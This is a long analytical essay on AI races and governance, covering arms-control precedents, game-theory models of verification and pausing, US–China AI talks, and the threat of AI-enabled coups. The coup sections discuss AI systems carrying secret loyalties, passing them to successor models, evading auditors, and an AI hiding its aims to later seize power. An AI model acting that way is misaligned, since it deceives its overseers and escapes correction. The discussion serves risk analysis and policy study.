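By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based missiles, and both were starting to build defences against them. These defences threatened to make the race worse, since the obvious way to counter them was to build more missiles. In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site per side. An interim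 agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted the lower number partly because they were ahead in warheads and bombers.

Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and set up a commission to discuss complaints. The ABM Treaty also restricted large radars. These took longer to build than any other part of a national missile defence, so a country preparing to break out of the treaty would have to start with them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. It was still unfinished in 1989, when the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take it down.

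The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. The United States left in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller countries such as North Korea, and by then Russia was too weak to do much in response. Both sides broadly kept to the freeze on launchers for several years after it expired in 1977. But the freeze did not cover warheads, and engineers had learned to put several on one missile. The two arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

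### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention also dates from 1972. It bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. Nixon's advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, and that American research might help poorer countries to copy them.

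The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

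Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but the United States had no way to show it. Inspections would have exposed the Soviet cheating and also protected the United States, which was keeping its word.

### What the lasting limits had in common

| Agreement | Balance between the parties | What each could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
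| Washington, 1922 | A ratio that all accepted at first | Battleships, over years of building | Held for 14 years |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Little inside the Soviet Union | Never began |
| Test ban, 1963 | Both had large, tested arsenals | Explosions in the air, within days | Still in force |
| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Similar missile forces | Silos and radars, from space | Freeze of five years, ABM Treaty of 30 |
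| Biological weapons, 1972 | Unknown | Almost nothing | Soviet Union broke it from the start |

The limits that held applied to large objects or events that outsiders could count. The parties were close enough in strength that none expected to win outright, and they shared a fear: ruinous spending in 1922, fallout and another Cuban crisis in 1963, and an endless contest between missiles and defences in 1972. Cheating on battleships or radars was slow, and although a banned nuclear test could be carried out quickly, the other side would know within days, which left the cheat little time to benefit. The speed of detection therefore matters only relative to how soon cheating brings an advantage.

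None of the three lasting agreements needed foreign inspectors on the ground. Daley explains this by citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access good enough to show compliance also reveals weaknesses that an enemy could use in a war. The superpowers avoided this problem in 1963 and 1972 by limiting only what they could already see. They accepted regular inspections in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so the obstacle was not permanent. But five famous cases cannot show how often such agreements succeed, and historians might have picked others.

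### Catching an AI defector in time

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a way to ask how good verification of an AI agreement would have to be. With the payoffs used earlier, each side gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a cheat gets 5. Suppose now that there is a chance *q* that the others catch the cheat after one round, before its lead becomes permanent. Otherwise it collects 5 in every round from then on. Multiplying each total by (1 − δ), as before, makes lasting cooperation worth 3, a successful escape worth 5 and a failed one worth 5 − 4δ. Cooperation pays when

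3 ≥ 5(1 − q) + q(5 − 4δ), which simplifies to δq ≥ 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement holds only if the others have at least a 56 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time. If the chance is below 50 per cent, the agreement fails however patient the rivals are. If a permanent lead is worth 20 in each later round instead of 5, the required chance rises from 56 to 91 per cent.

An AI developer could cheat in two ways. One is to build a secret data centre, which resembles the Krasnoyarsk radar. It takes a long time and a lot of electricity, so satellites have a fair chance of finding it early. The other is to use a known data centre for a forbidden training run, which is closer to the case of a Soviet vaccine institute. The building looks the same from above whatever its chips are doing, and the run could be over before anyone asks about it.

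Daley considers an agreement that would deal with both. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and request access if the numbers did not match. Special hardware might one day confirm how much computation took place without revealing what the developer was training. Other countries that host chips would also have to take part.

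This would give warning but would not stop anyone from developing stronger AI. Even so, Daley expects trouble, because solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better analysis of the records would catch more cheats, but it would also let a rival infer more secrets from the records. If a government withholds records to protect its secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the resulting doubts to demand more intrusive checks.

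The deal also depends on how long each side expects a lead to last. A leader that expects a permanent advantage has no reason to give its rival warning. If both sides think leads are temporary, neither loses much by agreeing. Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months suggests that leads are still temporary, but it is weak evidence about a system that could speed up its own development. So rivals would find it easiest to agree when coming first matters least, unless they also fear a disaster that would hit the winner.

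Amodei has proposed limits on AI along the lines of SALT. A close copy would cap something each side can count from outside, most likely chips or data centres. When SALT froze the number of launchers, engineers put more warheads on each one, and a cap on chips would probably encourage developers to get more out of every chip. Such a cap could still gain time, as the freeze did, but governments would have to revise it often. Companies could not simply agree on a cap themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

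### Does AI compare badly on every count?

Many sceptics accept this history but think AI is too different for it to help. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, makes this case most systematically. It compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the hardest to control on all of them.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
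|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Separable | Inseparable |
| Verification | Observable facilities | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Cost to reputation | High | High | Low |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
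| Time available | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Economic and military motives | Military only | Military only | Both |

Three of the eight reasons overlap, because the first, second and last rows all depend on AI being useful to the whole economy. This is still the best argument in the table. The countries that agreed to limit their navies in 1922 saved money by building less, whereas a country that limited AI would give up income as well as military strength.

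The row on verification is weaker. Although software is hard to observe, the data centres that train the most advanced systems are not. Biological weapons were also much harder to observe than the table suggests, as 17 years of Soviet cheating showed. Dasdan elsewhere cites research concluding that failures of verification made the biological convention largely ineffective, so it is odd to count the convention among the successes that AI cannot match.

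Barriers to entry are low for companies that copy last year's systems. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched some leading models with far less computing power, and Dasdan takes this as proof that money cannot protect a company's lead. But investors would hardly be preparing to finance trillions of dollars of spending if anyone could lead the field cheaply. The decades in the table are how long diplomats spent negotiating over chemical and nuclear weapons. The Washington conference, which the paper leaves out, reached an agreement in about twelve weeks once the governments wanted one.

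Dasdan also points to the drone war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite earlier international talks on weapons. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, while the treaties of 1922, 1963 and 1972 were between countries at peace with each other. Nobody expected those treaties to hold during a war for national survival.

The theory behind the table has a larger problem. Dasdan argues that speeding up is the better choice for each developer whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. He also argues that the danger of losing control of advanced AI outweighs even the winner's gains. A developer who believes the second claim has a good reason not to speed up when its rivals hold back, because speeding up would create a danger it could otherwise avoid. The game then looks more like a stag hunt, in which each player does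 best to cooperate if the others do. Dasdan could reply that developers ignore the danger, and he admits that this is the less certain part of the argument. But then the obstacle to an agreement is what people believe, which can change.

Dasdan predicts that voluntary pauses will either not happen or collapse quickly. Anthropic's training delay is a small counterexample so far, though it is only one company's decision.

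### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider the same danger in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* but reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically useful work. Each state either races or pauses to make its system safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* if there is a catastrophe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

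Take two equally capable states with *W* at 1, so that losing is worth nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. With the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper illustrates, a state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time. It can therefore expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C),

which falls below 0.5 once *C* is more than about 1.6. A catastrophe only has to be 1.6 times as bad as victory is good for a mutual pause to be stable. If the rival races anyway, pausing is the better response only when *C* is above about 8.9. Between the two values the states are in a stag hunt, and each will pause if it trusts the other to.

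The paper's formulas also show how much the result depends on its assumptions.

| Case | Lowest C at which a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|
| Equal states, 15 per cent risk | 1.6 |
| The same, but W is 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The same as the first, but one state is well ahead | 3.6 |
| Equal states, 5 per cent risk | 2.9 |
| The same, but racing gives as much speed as at 15 per cent | 6.8 |

"Well ahead" here means that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. The leader is then willing to pause, but the state behind has to fear catastrophe more before it will agree. This fits 1946, when the Soviet Union refused a freeze that would have kept it behind, and 1972, when it had caught up. The last two rows matter because the model assumes that a less dangerous race also gives less of an advantage. Without that assumption, the case for pausing is much weaker.

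Some other assumptions also favour a pause. A state that pauses removes all the risk and can still win, so the model describes a slower, perfectly safe race more than a ban. The states also choose only once, which leaves out the main worry about a real agreement, that one side will sign it and then cheat, and the main remedy, that the other side can retaliate. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the single round is unrealistic and that more competitors would probably make a pause harder.

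The argument is weakest on whether leaders fear a catastrophe enough to hold back. The paper takes its 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. To show that concern is rising, it cites petitions, American opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, but it has almost nothing on what Chinese leaders think. If presidents believed in a 15 per cent chance of extinction, they would, according to the model, pause whatever their rivals did. None has, so they presumably put the risk much lower or do not think about it in this way. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That is a reason to look closely at the paper's assumptions, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

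### The US–China dialogue

So far Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade talks, which included the two governments' first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported Bessent as saying that both governments wanted a hotline for AI incidents and a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and criminals or other groups who use AI for hacking. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the two presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

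Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental conflict. The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to in June 1963 after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It limited no weapons. The test ban followed within two months, though the hotline may have had little to do with it, since the crisis had pushed both governments towards both agreements.

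A US-China channel on AI could be useful even if it didn't lead to a treaty. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The two sides would have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who raised both questions before the presidents met again. It also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

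Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is less specific. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. A promise to keep people involved is also hard to verify, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered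 a computer's recommendation or just approved it.

The incident channel had made little visible progress. The White House had said in September that the two countries had agreed to establish one, but the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. Three days before the summit, the United States had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent also said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to 聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*.

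It is unclear whether the separate exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had set the next session for the 27th, eight days after the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

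## The view that AI will let a small group take or keep power

Some researchers worry more about what the people in charge of a very capable AI system could do to their own country than about what rival developers or states do to one another. A president, a general or the head of an AI company might use such a system to seize power, or to keep power they are legally required to give up. Until now, anyone who tried this has needed a lot of help.

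### Doing without other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, strike or warn others. If AI systems and robots could do their work, a small group could seize power without the many human supporters this once required. The paper calls this an AI-enabled coup.

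A plot is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. As a rough illustration, suppose that each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance of the plot staying secret is then 95 per cent with five people, 37 per cent with 100, and below 1 per cent with 500. Real people do not decide independently, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do and a whole garrison may join or hold back together. Still, a plotter who could replace most of the 500 with machines would have far fewer people who might expose the plot.

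Forethought's argument, published in April 2025, concerns AI well beyond the systems of that time. These future systems would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and robots would be able to replace soldiers. Forethought describes three ways such systems could help a small group take or keep power.

A leader could staff an institution with AI systems that obey only him. Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate, such as making services cheaper or keeping up with a rival army that is automating. The head of state often commands the armed forces, so a demand that military robots follow his orders would sound legitimate. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders that may be illegal, but a robot trained to follow both the law and the president needs a rule for cases where the two conflict. If designers leave the rule vague because they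 are rushing to prepare for a war, the robot may obey the president rather than the law. A strict rule has a drawback too, since no commander wants robots that misread the law and refuse lawful orders.

This route requires armies to automate much of their fighting. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a forecast from the website Metaculus that gave a 30 per cent chance of a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Fielding one such weapon would take far less automation than building an army that could capture a capital without human soldiers.

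An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its owner while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. If AI did most of the company's research, few employees would be able to notice, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. An army that tested only the finished product might find nothing wrong. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives as a demonstration, but these were crude and easy to detect. Forethought accepts that slipping a secret loyalty into a major product in 2025 would have been very difficult. It also doesn't claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one. It expects auditors to struggle mainly because the company may have better AI than they do, or may not let them see enough of the model and its training data.

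The third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems, which could arise even if no one puts AI into the army. Rising costs may leave only a few developers able to compete, and a government might merge those into a single project. Within a developer, managers may restrict dangerous capabilities to a handful of staff, while the chief executive insists on full access. Once AI can do the research, the company also no longer needs to give hundreds of researchers access. A few people might then get better advice on law, strategy and propaganda than all of their opponents. To prevent this, Forethought recommends sharing strong systems with several independent parties, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

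These dangers can reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI workers openly obey him could order them to build systems for the army that are secretly loyal to him. If he also had exclusive access to the best AI, others would find it harder to detect that loyalty.

### Losing control slowly

Hadshar thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. About half of the world's GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human work. Governments tax that work, so they gain when their citizens are healthy and well educated, and they lose when citizens strike. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to please voters and more reason to please the companies. The companies would then have far more influence over the government than large companies already have over their regulators.

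In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar described how this might look in the United States. Elections would continue, but party officials would choose candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the technology companies that ran them. Voters without jobs would back whoever promised the largest payments. A small group of wealthy people would decide foreign policy and investment. Most citizens might not mind, because they would be getting richer.

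People could resist only if they understood what was happening. Companies and governments might hide what their systems could do, and events might move too quickly for journalists and courts to follow without AI of their own. The AI might favour its maker even if nobody intended it to. Qureshi asked why people would trust an AI system's account of powerful people. Hadshar replied that people believe much of what they read on the internet, although they could dismiss it all for similar reasons. She accepted that people might stop using AI if its advice were bad enough, which would avoid some of the worst outcomes. She is more worried about bias too subtle to drive anyone away.

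In the most extreme version, one company or country becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of world GDP. If an AI company started at that size and grew by 50 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would take about 14 years to match the rest of the world. It would actually take longer, because revenue includes the cost of everything the company buys from others. The company would also have to stop its technology from spreading throughout that time. Hadshar calls the economic routes speculative. A milder version, in which governments come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue, could happen under much less extreme conditions.

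### The resource curse

States funded by oil revenue are the usual precedent for this kind of dependence. Such a government needs its citizens less, so it can keep taxes low, buy off some critics and pay security forces to suppress the rest. Political scientists call the result the resource curse, a term economists also use for slow growth in such states.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exports of other commodities did not.

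Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that oil-rich autocracies had something else in common that explained their politics, such as weak institutions that predated the oil. So they compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

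Andersen and Ross (2014) split the same data by period in *The Big Oil Change*. The table gives a country's yearly chance of becoming democratic, in per cent, by the value of the oil it produced per person.

| | Under $100 | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 0.74 |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether an autocracy became democratic. At the rates seen after that, an autocracy with little or no oil would have a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, while a major oil producer would have a 15 per cent chance.

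Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in the earlier comparison. Haber and Menaldo had observed that oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy in the same years.

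The dispute is therefore largely about dates, and each side is right about its own period. The size of the effect since 1980 is less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's statistical models, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. Andersen and Ross think these models understate the effect because they combine autocracies with democracies, and other studies find that oil has no average effect in democracies.

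If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. This count alone proves little because many other countries became more democratic in the same decades, an objection Andersen and Ross had also raised against Haber and Menaldo. A more careful comparison, which measures each country against the general trend among the 36, shows democracy scores rising by about nine points out of 100 over 15 years. In the countries with revenue data, government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of GDP in the first ten years, which fits the theory.

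The small Gulf monarchies also complicate the evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power. Without oil and British protection, larger neighbours might have absorbed some of them. Oil may therefore have increased the number of autocratic states, which would make it look as if oil helped autocrats stay in power. Some scholars find that oil has a negligible effect on the survival of autocracies once they correct for this.

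Even if the resource curse is real, it mostly supports the fear that AI could help existing autocracies last. It does little to show that established democracies would decay, since Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. The curse also concerns revenue that governments control, while AI revenue now goes mainly to private companies. The closest parallel to the oil nationalizations of the 1970s would be a government taking over its country's AI industry.

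Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes have differed widely in how they treat them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's rulers feared a revolt and spent money to prevent one. AI might weaken that motive by making revolts easier to spot and suppress, work for which oil governments still needed human police and soldiers.

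### The East India Company

Oil made existing governments richer, but the English East India Company was a private firm that became a government. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it fortify its trading posts, raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers. For about 150 years it was mainly a trading company with some forts on the coast. By the 1740s the Mughal empire, which had ruled most of India, was breaking up into competing states. The Company was fighting a rival French company in southern India, and both began training large numbers of Indian soldiers, called sepoys, to fight in the European way.

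In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj-ud-Daula, captured the East India Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it, then joined a plot with local bankers and one of the ruler's own commanders, Mir Jafar. At the battle of Plassey in June 1757 Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept a large part of that army out of the fighting. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, and he paid it and its officers enormous sums. After the Company won again at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where at least 20 million people lived. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory. By the early 1800s the Company had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian.

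Parliament regained control in stages. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a banking crisis in Britain, the Company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773 alongside the loan. The Act created a governor-general and a council in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers their letters from India on revenue and military matters. The arrangement worked badly because three of the four councillors opposed the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, and could outvote him, and because a letter from London could take six months to arrive.

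The India Act of 1784 went further by setting up a Board of Control in London, which included senior ministers and could overrule the directors on government and war. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. The Act also condemned wars of conquest, but the Company's governors went on fighting them for decades. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and all its commercial business in 1833. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers in the north of the country mutinied, and a wider revolt followed. In 1858, after British forces had largely suppressed the revolt, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown.

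This is good evidence that a company can acquire the powers of a state without its own government stopping it. Parliament took 16 years after Plassey to pass its first serious law on the Company, and 27 to pass one that gave ministers real control. But Parliament always had some hold over the Company, which needed its charter renewed, its loans approved and the Royal Navy's protection. The directors lived in London, and their army was on the other side of the world, where it could not threaten Parliament. An AI company's systems, by contrast, would operate in the country whose government had to restrain it.

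The Company also never stopped depending on Indian bankers, tax collectors and, above all, soldiers. When many of the soldiers rebelled, it lost control of India. Forethought argues that an army of machines would remove this check. Indians gained little say in government when control passed to London, and British rule lasted until 1947.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Some people who think a modest lead in technology could be enough for a takeover cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, while Atahualpa's army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. The Spaniards had steel weapons, horses and guns. They also had experience of earlier conquests, including the tactic of seizing a ruler,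 while Atahualpa knew almost nothing about the Spaniards.

The usual reply is that disease and local allies explain much of the Spaniards' success. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed many of the city's people, including the new emperor. Cortés returned in 1521 with tens of thousands of allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had been fighting for decades. In Peru an epidemic, possibly smallpox, seems to have killed the previous emperor in the 1520s. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when Pizarro arrived. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined the Spaniards, but the last Inca stronghold still held out until 1572.

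The Portuguese campaigns in Asia help to roughly separate the effects of technology from those of disease, because no epidemic had weakened their opponents. In 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque captured Malacca, one of the region's richest ports, with little more than 1,000 men. But the Portuguese mostly held ports and sea routes and never conquered a large Asian empire. Better ships and guns could be enough to take a city, but the conquests of Mexico and Peru probably also required the epidemics and local allies.

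The famous cases are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched inland from the coast of Florida with about 300 men, and only four are known to have survived. A base rate would have to include failed expeditions like his.

Cortés, Pizarro and Clive all found local allies who hated the existing ruler and thought they could use the newcomers. These alliances weaken the claim that technology can replace human support, but they do not make the precedent reassuring. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges afterwards but lost their independence. A small group with superior AI might likewise find politicians or officers willing to help it, each expecting to stay in control.

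### Would anyone be able to stop it?

People who doubt that AI will concentrate power point out that a plotter's opponents would have AI too. If several companies have systems of similar strength, opponents can use them to plan, defend their computers and check official claims. This argument depends on leads staying short, and on the other companies making their best systems available and opposing the plot. It is stronger against a chief executive than against a president, who may command the whole army however many companies supplied its robots. Forethought agrees that several developers are safer than one, and wants armies to buy from more than one supplier. But it warns that small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

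Another hope is that auditors will catch the danger early. They could test a model in thousands of situations, study how it works internally and search its training data for signs of a hidden loyalty. Suppose that four teams each have a 30 per cent chance of finding one. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. If they all use the same AI tool and it has a blind spot, the chance may be little better than 30 per cent. Early detection also depends on auditors having enough access and tools comparable to the AI company's. Somebody must then be able to act on what they find, as ministers could in 1773 because the East India Company needed their money.

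Almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took over, including most people who are powerful now. So they have strong reasons to unite against such a group, as Khrushchev and his colleagues did against Beria in 1953. Hadshar takes this argument seriously, but it depends on people noticing in time and trusting one another enough to act. Both are harder if the change is gradual or if people get their information from biased systems.

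A would-be dictator might also decide not to rely on AI for a coup because it could turn on him, but only if he can see that it is unreliable. An AI that hid its aims might help him take power and later take it for itself.

The simplest reply is that AI may never become capable enough to let a small group take or keep power. The gains from using AI to improve AI might be small, in which case no developer would get far ahead and people would remain necessary for a long time. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped advancing at its current level, she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power.

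Rival countries are a further check on a small group's power. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell behind states with which it was inevitably compared. This check assumes that no country gets so far ahead in AI that the others can no longer constrain it. It can also be slow, since the Soviet Union lasted nearly 70 years.

Safeguards may shift power from one group to another instead of spreading it. Audits of AI systems for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but Hadshar pointed out that they would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly keeping a way to switch off systems that a government was abusing. Closer government oversight of AI companies would limit what their executives could do, but give officials more chances to misuse the technology. Giving legislatures, courts and outside auditors strong AI is meant to avoid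 this trade-off, but it would work only while those institutions remained independent of the president and the companies.

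## The view that these precedents are a poor guide to AI

Sceptics think AI differs so much from battleships and warheads that lessons from those cases may not apply. They object to reasoning from past rivalries, while people who expect races, treaties or takeovers all reason this way and disagree mainly about which rivalries to look at.

### How AI differs from a weapon

A battleship was useful only for war, so the countries that agreed to scrap battleships in 1922 gave up little of civilian value. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The same model can help a hospital, a bank and an army, so a limit strict enough to hold back the army would also hold back the hospital. Governments could limit only military uses, but then someone would have to distinguish permitted systems from forbidden ones that might run on the same software.

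Companies also develop most AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that governments closely guard nuclear weapons, whereas the American military now depends heavily on private industry for new technology. Private shipyards built many of the dreadnoughts too, but navies were the only customers, so a government could stop the work by cancelling its orders. A government that wanted to slow AI would have to regulate companies with millions of other customers.

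A trained model is a file, and nobody can recall the copies once a company has released it or a thief has stolen it. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Inspectors could track chips instead, but according to Hatz, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

AI also changes quickly. By McNamara's count, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have nuclear weapons, came into force about 25 years after the first such weapons were built. Anthropic expected its rivals to match its Mythos model within 18 months.

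These objections mainly weaken comparisons with arms control. The precedents for cartels and captured regulators involve companies that sell ordinary products, and the East India Company was a private firm, so those cases become more relevant if AI resembles a normal industry more closely.

### Is there an AI arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that military competition in AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, which it takes from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under that definition, the rivals must be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. Their military spending must also grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of the rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes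 as high as 20 to 25.

The United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, so Scharre's case depends on spending. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. That is a small share, but it covers a single year, and Wallace's test concerns growth in the whole budget. The Pentagon could have quadrupled its AI spending in a year and raised the growth of its budget by only about two percentage points. The test can therefore detect a race in AI only after AI has become a large part of military spending.

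Total military spending in 2025 does not show an arms race between the two countries either. The table uses figures from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. All changes are adjusted for inflation, and the second column is an average calculated from the change over the whole period.

| | Change in 2025, per cent | Average yearly change, 2016–2025, per cent |
|---|---|---|
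| United States | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| China | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Russia | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Germany | 24 | 9.0 |
| Poland | 23 | 13.3 |

China's increase in military spending was its largest in a decade but still below 10 per cent. Spending grew fastest in Europe, where governments were reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, not to AI.

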